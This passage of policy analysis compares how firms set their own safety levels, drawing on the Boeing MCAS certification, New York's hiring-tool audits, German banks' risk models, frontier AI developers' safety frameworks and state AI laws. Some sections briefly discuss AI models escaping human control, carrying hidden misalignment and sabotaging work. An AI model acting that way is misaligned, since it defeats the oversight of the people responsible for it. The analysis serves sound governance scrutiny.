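It is less clear that Boeing chose the class "major" for MCAS while believing that a stricter one was correct. Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for all its aircraft, and FAA guidance permitted them, so it did not invent them to get MCAS into a milder class. Boeing also says it told regulators many times about MCAS's wider operating range. FAA test pilots did know about the redesign, but the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not.

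The official reviews don't settle the question either. The FAA's draft review found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances". A later review by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, and that the process handled new technology in old aircraft models poorly. The House committee was very critical of Boeing, but wrote that it was "difficult to know" whether the company had withheld information to deceive or through bad judgment.

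Boeing's attempt to make MCAS look routine mattered even if the class was an honest mistake, because it made outsiders less likely to question the class. JATR believed that FAA staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have asked for a separate technical paper on it, which would probably have identified the danger that the stabilizer could overpower the pilot's controls. The FAA also handed most of the checking over to Boeing, which was responsible for 28 of 87 certification plans in late 2013 and all 91 by March 2017.

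There was also real uncertainty about how pilots react to abnormal situations. A later Department of Transportation review found that the FAA lacked numerical data on this, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. But a firm can interfere with attempts to reduce such uncertainty. When the FAA tested pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure before letting the 737 Max fly again, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the tests, according to a report by Senate Commerce Committee staff.

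### Hiring tools in New York

An employer can avoid New York City's law on hiring software by deciding that the law doesn't apply to it. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex. They must also post the results online and notify applicants. The law sets no limit on how biased the tool may be.

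Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same tool but weighs the two equally does not.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators, posing as job seekers, searched for the required documents from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

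The data don't establish that about 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not use hiring software at all, and others may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover their tool. An employer may still be looking for an auditor, may have sent its notices by email, or may have kept a finished audit private. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a problem the study calls "null compliance", so researchers can count the employers that show they comply but not the ones that break the law.

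Employers have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit might help the person who brings it. A cautious lawyer could reasonably prefer that the employer not measure its software's bias at all.

Auditors of hiring tools compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7. American employers try to stay above 0.8, because a lower ratio suggests illegal discrimination and may lead to an investigation. Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. This may be because most hiring tools are reasonably fair by this measure, or because employers with worse results kept them private.

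Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that a crowd-sourced tracker had found audits from 25 companies, two of which later took them down. The city had received no complaints at that time, which isn't very reassuring, because it relies on complaints to find violations and rejected applicants seldom know that software screened them.

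The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the city did little proactive enforcement in that period. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller as calling enforcement "ineffective". The city struggled most to identify violations when employers had disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

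City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post. This suggests the city was missing violations that a more careful reviewer could find. It doesn't show how many employers wrongly decided the law didn't apply to them, because to determine that, an auditor would need to see how recruiters use the scores. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

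Vague wording was again only part of the problem. The city's definition is fairly detailed, and an honest employer could usually apply it. But it depends on how much weight recruiters give a score, which only the employer knows. If nobody else can check whether a precise trigger has been met, it gives a firm nearly as much freedom as a vague one.

### Self-classification under the AI Act

Providers of AI systems in the EU will have a similar choice when they decide whether a hiring tool is high-risk or merely "preparatory". The requirements for high-risk hiring tools do not apply until December 2027, so it is not yet possible to study firms that have to comply, as the New York study did. A provider's opinion of its own risk level before then would be weak evidence of how it will classify its tools later, because calling a system high-risk still has few consequences for the provider.

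Once the requirements apply, researchers can learn more than they could in New York, because they can count the exempt systems in the EU database and see which conditions providers cite most often. If, for example, 80% of the hiring tools in the database were listed as "preparatory", the authorities would have good reason to check a sample. But a provider that decides its system isn't on the list of high-risk uses doesn't have to register, so its absence from the database would be as hard to interpret as a missing audit in New York.

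### Banks that estimate their own risk

The best evidence on low estimates comes from banking, where regulators adopted something close to pure proportionality. A bank's capital is money from its owners, which absorbs losses on loans before depositors lose anything. Banks would often rather hold less of it, so regulators set a minimum. The old rules set a flat requirement for each broad category of loan. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A fixed formula then turned this estimate into a capital requirement, which was higher for riskier loans.

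*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares different banks' estimates for the same company, since one bank's customers may be safer than another's. This was possible because German banks moved to the new system one group of loans at a time, as supervisors had to approve each model first. A company could therefore have loans from two banks that were both adopting the system, with one loan already under the new rules and the other still under the old ones. Both banks estimated the company's probability of default in the same year, but the estimate affected the capital requirement only for the bank whose loan was under the new rules.

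Banks' estimates of default probability were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the capital requirement. For a typical borrower, with a default probability of 0.38%, this lowered the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. A bank that would otherwise need €100 million in capital for loans like these could hold €82.5 million to €87.5 million instead.

The gap was larger when Behn and colleagues compared the estimates with actual defaults. If banks had used the actual default rates, the requirement for loans under the new rules would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that the estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Some of this could be ordinary forecasting error, since the German economy went through a downturn in these years, but the bias continued through the recovery and didn't appear in loans still under the old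 rules.

The gap also grew with the benefit to the bank, a pattern that honest errors shouldn't follow. It was largest for borrowers with low default probabilities, where the formula gives the biggest saving for a small reduction in the estimate. It was also larger at banks that were short of capital and at banks whose business was mostly lending.

The interest rates suggest that the banks knew about the risk. The banks charged higher rates on the loans under the new rules, even though their models rated these loans as safer. A bank that believed its models would presumably have charged those borrowers less.

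But Behn and colleagues think it more likely that the reform changed the banks' incentives, and through them how well the models worked, than that the banks simply rewrote their numbers. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new rules. The worst underestimates were for new loans. By 2010, estimates for loans from the year after the reform were about one percentage point further below the actual default rate than estimates for loans from the year before.

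A firm can get a low figure without falsifying anything. Suppose a bank's analysts build five honest models of the same risk. Each is right on average, but they typically miss by 20% in either direction, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If the bank submits whichever model gives the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about 23% too low on average, because the lowest of five draws from a bell curve lies about 1.16 standard deviations below the middle. A supervisor who examined the submitted model would find nothing wrong with it. (There is no evidence that German banks did exactly this, but the example shows how a large bias could arise with no dishonest calculation in the file.)

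A precise formula does not by itself stop a firm from understating its risk. The banks' capital formula set exactly how much capital a given estimate required, but the banks chose the inputs. Many had more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, which a supervisor could hardly check one by one. Under one version of the rules, banks estimated only the probability of default. Under another, they also estimated how much they would lose if the borrower defaulted and how much the borrower would owe at that point, and the required capital matched actual losses even less well.

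Boeing's assessment of MCAS is a smaller example of the same problem. In one part of the flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres an aircraft can fly), an MCAS failure counted as "hazardous", which meant it could happen at most once in 10 million hours. Boeing met this exact limit by multiplying the chance of a failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in that part of the envelope, so MCAS itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. JATR called this method non-standard because, in its view, the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights.

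One possible response is to go back to cruder rules. Behn and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Glaeser and Shleifer that simple rules can work better than sophisticated ones when enforcement is difficult. A flat requirement gives a bank no reason to understate its risk, but it penalises careful lending because it treats safe and risky loans in the same category alike. Similarly, if every AI hiring tool had to meet the same requirements whatever harm its maker estimated, makers would gain nothing by lowering their estimates, but they also wouldn't save on compliance by building safer tools.

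### Leaving harms out of the count

Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS also left out part of the danger. The testers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, and the pilots felt the control column get heavier and saw the nose go down. But in real aircraft, the faulty sensor that set off MCAS also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On the two flights that crashed and on an earlier one that landed safely, the pilots all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

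This example is slightly imperfect, because Boeing did consider the main harm, losing control of the aircraft, although it tested for it only in the easiest conditions. FAA regulations required manufacturers to consider the warnings a crew would receive, but the guidance did not make clear how to treat many warnings at once. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to see how pilots responded to MCAS whatever the cause, which is a sensible thing to test. The NTSB described the alarms missing from the test as a weakness in Boeing's assumptions and did not accuse it of hiding anything. The evidence shows that the test was too narrow, but not that Boeing narrowed it to get a milder hazard class.

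New York City's hiring law is an AI example, although the city made most of the decisions about which harms to leave out. Its audits cover race, ethnicity and sex, but not age or disability. In 2023 the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law settled its first case about a hiring algorithm, which had automatically rejected older applicants. A tool like that could get perfect scores in a New York audit without its maker hiding anything or interpreting any vague words, because the list of harms is precise and doesn't include age.

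Employers can also leave data from particular periods out of an audit. The law allows this as long as they disclose it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Suppose a tool selected 50% of men in both 2023 and 2024, but only 32% of women in 2023 and 45% in 2024. If equal numbers applied each year, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.77 for both years together, which is low enough to attract attention. Without 2023 it is 0.90. The employer may have a good reason to leave out 2023, for example if the vendor has since fixed the software. Readers can see from the disclosure that a year is missing, but they would need the missing data to know whether it made a difference.

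### Estimates that nobody can check

Researchers could detect the banks' low estimates because many companies borrow money and some of them default every year. But a single supervisor would need a lot of data. Suppose a bank estimates that 0.30% of its borrowers will default in a year, but the true rate is 0.38%. A supervisor who wants to be 95% sure before objecting would need data on about 12,700 borrowers to have an even chance of catching the error. The number would be higher in practice because companies tend to default together during recessions.

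Understated risk is much harder to detect for the worst AI harms. Suppose five developers each estimate a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that their models will contribute to a disaster, and the true chance for each is 1 in 1,000. The chance of no disaster in ten years would be 95%, compared with 99.5% if the estimates were right. So developers who understated the risk by a factor of ten, whether deliberately or by mistake, would most likely have the same clean record as developers who reported it accurately.

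## What AI developers' own policies specify

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, estimate the risk of such disasters themselves and, for the most part, decide how low that risk has to be. Each publishes a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Thirteen organisations had one by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

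### Why developers set their own level

A company that writes software for cars or aircraft can follow ISO 26262 or DO-178C. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls this an indirect assessment, because the company only has to show that it followed the standard. The standard's writers have already decided how much care each degree of risk needs. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to work out for themselves how much assurance is enough.

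A developer could still build a safety case for its model from scratch. Barrett and colleagues examined part of one, which argues that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. They asked how confident a reader should be in the argument, separately from what it claims. If a weather forecaster's predictions of sun come true 19 times out of 20, a forecast of sun deserves 95% confidence. A developer can be more confident in a modest claim, such as that the chance of an attack costing over $1 billion is below 1%, than in a bold one, such as that the model poses no cyber risk.

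The part of the safety case that Barrett and colleagues examined had seven components, and its claim held only if all seven did. For 95% confidence in the claim, a reader would need 99.3% confidence in each component, because the 5% of doubt is divided among them. A whole safety case has far more components, and with 70 the required confidence in each would be about 99.93%. Barrett and colleagues think such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for judgments about the future. Using independent arguments for the same claim might help. If two such arguments each deserve 80% confidence, the chance that both fail is only 4%.

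Even 95% confidence in the argument for a model's safety would be modest compared with what older industries expect. The other 5% is the chance that the argument is wrong, not the chance of a disaster, since the model may do no harm even then. But if the model had a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster whenever the argument was wrong, the overall chance would be 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the American limit for damage to a reactor core.

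### Four frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. Some of its triggers are fairly exact. One is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Another is met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by about 81.

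The policy is much less exact about what a developer must achieve after crossing a threshold. For known types of weapon, the developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 without the model and 1 in 800 with it. The model has then raised the risk by 25%, and the policy gives no way to tell whether that increase is significant.

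Even this goal is only a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic lists its own plans in a separate column, and these can be weaker. For new weapons that could do as much damage as Covid-19, it recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly level 4 on the think tank RAND's scale, so that even well-funded attackers would probably fail. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as those it already uses for known weapons, and to extend them to more kinds of use.

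The company also publishes regular assessments, which express likelihood in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes severe hidden misalignment (goals that conflict with what developers intended) throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean 2% and 60%, which leaves a 0.8% chance of unmitigated misalignment. Another might take them to mean 0.1% and 70%, which leaves 0.03%. Both readings seem reasonable, but the resulting chances differ by a factor of more than 25.

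The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and for a Critical model the promise also covers development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this is not much of a commitment because OpenAI specified too little about the level of assurance.

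Google DeepMind (2025) uses Critical Capability Levels and aims to address risks "in proportion to their severity". The company itself makes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".

Williams and colleagues quote Meta's 2025 framework, under which a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, each could argue that the catastrophe would have been possible with the other's model, and on a literal reading neither model would have crossed the threshold.

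| Company | Harms covered | Trigger | Required result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | A model reaches a described ability | A "strong argument" that catastrophe does not become significantly more likely (recommended, not promised) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Severe harms, including from cyberattacks | High or Critical capability | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | The company's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
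| Google DeepMind | Severe harms from the most capable models | A Critical Capability Level | Recommended security, and a finding that the risk is acceptable | The company |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes in listed scenarios | A model "uniquely enables" a scenario | Development stops at the critical level | The company |

None of the four frameworks states what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. A music recommender would, sensibly, trigger none of them. For a model that could help someone make a weapon, the frameworks are most precise about when the company must act and least precise about how safe the result must be.

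### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first policy, from 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the unconditional promise to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, those others would set the pace and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

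In return, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, though it calls these goals "not hard commitments". Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. If one has, and the public report leaves out important information, an outside review is compulsory. A review is also compulsory if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one.

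The main changes at the three largest developers were these:

| Date | Change | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind makes some measures depend on whether competitors adopt them | Lowered |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Raised |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Lowered |
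| April 2025 | OpenAI reduces four risk levels to two | Clarified |
| April 2025 | OpenAI moves persuasion out of the framework and adds a clause on competitors | Lowered |
| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires its level 3 security to stop sophisticated insiders | Lowered |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind sharpens its definitions and removes one of its references to competitors | Clarified |
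| February 2026 | Anthropic stops promising acceptable risk regardless of competitors | Lowered |
| February 2026 | Anthropic introduces Risk Reports | Raised, for disclosure |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas | Probably raised |
| April 2026 | Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research more clearly | Clarified |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's oversight trust gains the power to request outside reviews | Raised, for oversight |
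| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its threshold for automated research | Lowered |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a Risk Report, but fewer employees see the full text | Mixed |

OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels from its Preparedness Framework, so a model just below High now has no level. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the removal as a simplification, and the two levels required little anyway. But *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the update, argues that they gave people a scale for thinking about how dangerous each model was.

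The change to the insider requirement took effect eight days before Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4, and the timing looks convenient for the company. Anthropic's reason is that the weapons threat involves many users getting past a model's safeguards, and that a few employees who could steal the model add little to it. That may well be right, but Anthropic could change the requirement without outside approval.

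Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual speed this year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the usual speed, so they doubled the rate of progress. With the July change, Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration and here there is none. This reading of the original purpose is defensible, but it is also the more lenient one.

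A company can also loosen a requirement after failing to meet it. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) found that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of some others. It published these lapses and judged the risk minimal. The next version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six, on the grounds that rushed tests were worse.

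Most of the clear reductions in requirements concern what a developer must achieve, and most of the clear increases concern what it must disclose or let others review. More disclosure makes a low level of safety easier to criticise but doesn't directly raise it.

### Twelve developers against 65 criteria

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published a much broader comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scores twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check it.

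Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
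| Overall | 18% | 51% |

A developer that wanted better governance could find most of what it needed in its competitors' policies, but far less help with analysing and evaluating risks, which includes stating how much risk is acceptable. On that question, every company scored below 25%. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

A company that doesn't state how safe is safe enough still sets a level implicitly through its choice of safety measures. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders then find it difficult to scrutinise that level or notice when it slips. The company sets this minimum itself, yet even it may not know exactly where the minimum is.

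Assurance was also weak. Developers mostly responded to the risk of people losing control of a model by describing open research directions instead of measures they would take. Many developers promised to develop safeguards later, so nobody could judge in advance whether those safeguards would be enough. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. Independent internal checks were rare. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer.

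The assessors scored written policies, so a careless company with a long policy might score higher than a careful one with a short policy. They mainly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their criteria also follow a framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped to write, so a low score partly means that a company organises risk management differently from how SaferAI would. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. These objections apply less to the finding about acceptable risk than to the overall scores, because anyone can check whether the policies state a limit.

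### When a competitor takes more risk

In October 2025, at least six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) had policies that at least implicitly compared the risk from their own models with the risk from other companies' models. OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. It allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

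The reasoning behind such clauses has some merit. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, strict safeguards on another company's equally capable model may protect nobody, while taking time and money and perhaps driving away customers. Similar comparisons are common in other fields. One principle in European transport is that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

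Total risk could rise if a company relaxes its safeguards after misjudging a competitor. The company first has to know that the competitor's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Both are hard to establish, since Anthropic struggled to determine what its own Claude Opus 4 could do, and competitors keep some of their safeguards secret. A company that would save money by concluding that its competitor is reckless may also not look hard for evidence against this.

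Even with perfect information, the argument works only for some harms. Suppose a chatbot with relaxed safeguards gives dangerous medical advice that seriously harms one user in a million each year. If it has 100 million users, it harms 100 people a year. If a second company with 300 million users relaxes its safeguards to match, the total rises to 400. The second company's users would not otherwise have received the bad advice, so the first company's relaxed safeguards do not justify the second company's decision.

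For deliberate misuse, the argument assumes that criminals know which model is the most dangerous, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three assumptions. The argument hardly works for loss of control, because if each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. Escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

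Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten decisions each raise the total risk by 5%, and each company calls its own 5% insignificant, the risk ends up 63% higher. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer, which prevents it from becoming the worst, but it doesn't specify by how much. If a competitor's safeguards keep getting weaker, OpenAI could let its own weaken too, as long as they stay slightly stronger.

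Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill even without that mine. Some courts would hold all five owners liable anyway, and an AI company that weakened its safeguards after recognising the danger might be held liable in a similar way.

Anthropic's clause has changed since that brief. Its 2025 policy let it lower its safeguards, as an exception, if a competitor was dangerous enough. Now it commits to delaying a highly capable model only in certain situations. One is when it has a clear lead and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Another is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. This second commitment doesn't apply if even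 one of those competitors can't make a strong safety argument, however careful the others are.

If Anthropic relies on such a comparison to justify a major decision, its board and its oversight trust must approve the Risk Report, which has to explain what Anthropic knows about its competitors. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases. These procedures are better than letting the chief executive decide quietly, but the people who follow them still work for or oversee the company that wants to release the model.

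### Who should choose the level

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies, argue that a society should decide democratically how much risk to human life it accepts. Nuclear engineering and defence already have established risk thresholds. For AI, they say, developers and AI safety organisations have taken over the decision and replaced established safety methods with poorly defined alternatives. They also think that talk of an arms race and of speculative existential dangers has made people accept lower safety thresholds, especially for military AI.

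Whether developers have displaced publicly set limits depends on how the AI is used. Reactors have such limits, and an operator would displace them by accepting a language model in a safety role because it had passed its developer's tests for weapons knowledge. There was no public limit for general-purpose chatbots, and Levy and Perl found that even the AI Act doesn't contain one. The older limits were also set less democratically than Khlaaf and West's argument suggests, since regulators often seem to have copied them from one another.

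Still, a company that profits from releasing a model is a poor choice to decide how much risk everyone else should bear, even if nobody else was making that decision before. Anthropic partly agrees, writing in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough.

### Cases of extra caution

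Several developers have interpreted their own policies cautiously, treating a model as potentially dangerous without waiting for proof. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 was an early example, and OpenAI faced a similar choice with its model Astra in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before.

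Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described tighter security and more monitoring. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By acting before the evidence was complete, OpenAI gained more than three weeks.

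The wording of the trigger mattered here. If tests suggest a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a company that acts only when the ability is more likely than not would do nothing, while a company that acts unless it can rule the ability out would apply the stricter measures. "Rule out" is vague, since it could mean a chance below 5% or below 0.1%, but either threshold is much more cautious than waiting for proof.

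The Astra case also shows a weakness of the framework. The critic of the 2025 version had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. By the time a model came close to that threshold, the company was rewriting the framework, so it was deciding what the strictest level should require while a valuable product depended on the decision. It may have decided well, but a carmaker with a level D hazard knows what level D requires before it designs the car.

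Anthropic had a comparable problem with its threshold for automated research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgments than the company would like. It had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, without waiting to be sure whether the model had crossed the threshold.

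METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later examined a similar judgment. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR saw a private version of the August report and a large amount of unpublished data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, though METR could disclose whether the removals mattered. This is an improvement on a company assessing its own models, even though METR could not overrule Anthropic.

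The latest precaution may be the most expensive. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause does not cover development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still considers a halt to development infeasible and undesirable.

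Amodei also argues that good safety practices spread between companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it can counteract the commercial pressure to cut corners, which he accepts is very real. The evidence for this is his own account, and he has an obvious interest in it. In the traffic-light experiment, a good example raised compliance by much less than a bad one lowered it. Companies competing for scarce researchers may respond more strongly to good examples than the players in that experiment did, but it would be risky to rely on this.

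These cases are good evidence that developers don't always choose the lowest level of safety they can defend. They are weaker evidence that the levels chosen are high enough, because no outside body has set a level to compare them with. A company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Amodei himself now wants legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development, and that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

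## What recent AI laws leave to developers

Three American states have turned the frontier safety framework from a voluntary policy into a legal duty. California went first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York followed that December with the RAISE Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with SB 315. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but they let each developer decide how low its risk has to be.

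The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's compute threshold. Most of the duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. A company that only makes a music recommender would have no duties under these laws.

### Which catastrophes count

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws,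 under *California SB 53* (2025).

This definition is fairly exact about which harms count, and it leaves out many. If a model gave a reactor's operators bad advice that led to a meltdown and killed hundreds of people, that would probably not meet the definition, because bad advice is not a weapon, a crime or an escape. The video feed that causes 300 eating disorders a year would not meet it either, because those harms happen one at a time. Other laws may cover such cases, but developers don't have to address them in their frameworks.

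The definition is much less exact about how likely the harm must be for a risk to count as catastrophic. The state laws give a number of deaths but describe the likelihood only as "material", whereas limits on large accidents in other industries also give a frequency. Under the formula F × Nᵃ = C, if one death is tolerable once in 1,000 years, an accident with 51 deaths is tolerable once in 51,000 years when a is 1, and once in 2.6 million years when a is 2. SB 53 does not indicate which of these frequencies is closer to "material".

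Even if SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk included a precise frequency, it would not limit the risk, because the law uses the definition to determine what a developer's framework has to cover. The law does not forbid developers from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

New York nearly set a standard for how much risk is acceptable. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. That standard was vague, but it did address the level of risk. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with amendments, which removed the standard. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York "neatly into alignment" with California.

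Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word, as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, give New York's figure as 100 people instead of 50, but that was the figure in the 2025 bill and may be out of date. The laws differ more in how they check on developers:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
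|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Largest fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Largest fine for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

### A duty to keep one's own promises

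SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including security, internal governance, the use of outside assessors and the measures it takes against catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to decide whether a model could pose such a risk. The developer therefore sets both the capability thresholds and the safety required once a model crosses them.

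The law mentions proportionality only in the legislature's findings, which explain why the legislature acted. One finding is that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The findings impose no duties, so a developer would not break the law merely by failing to take proportional care.

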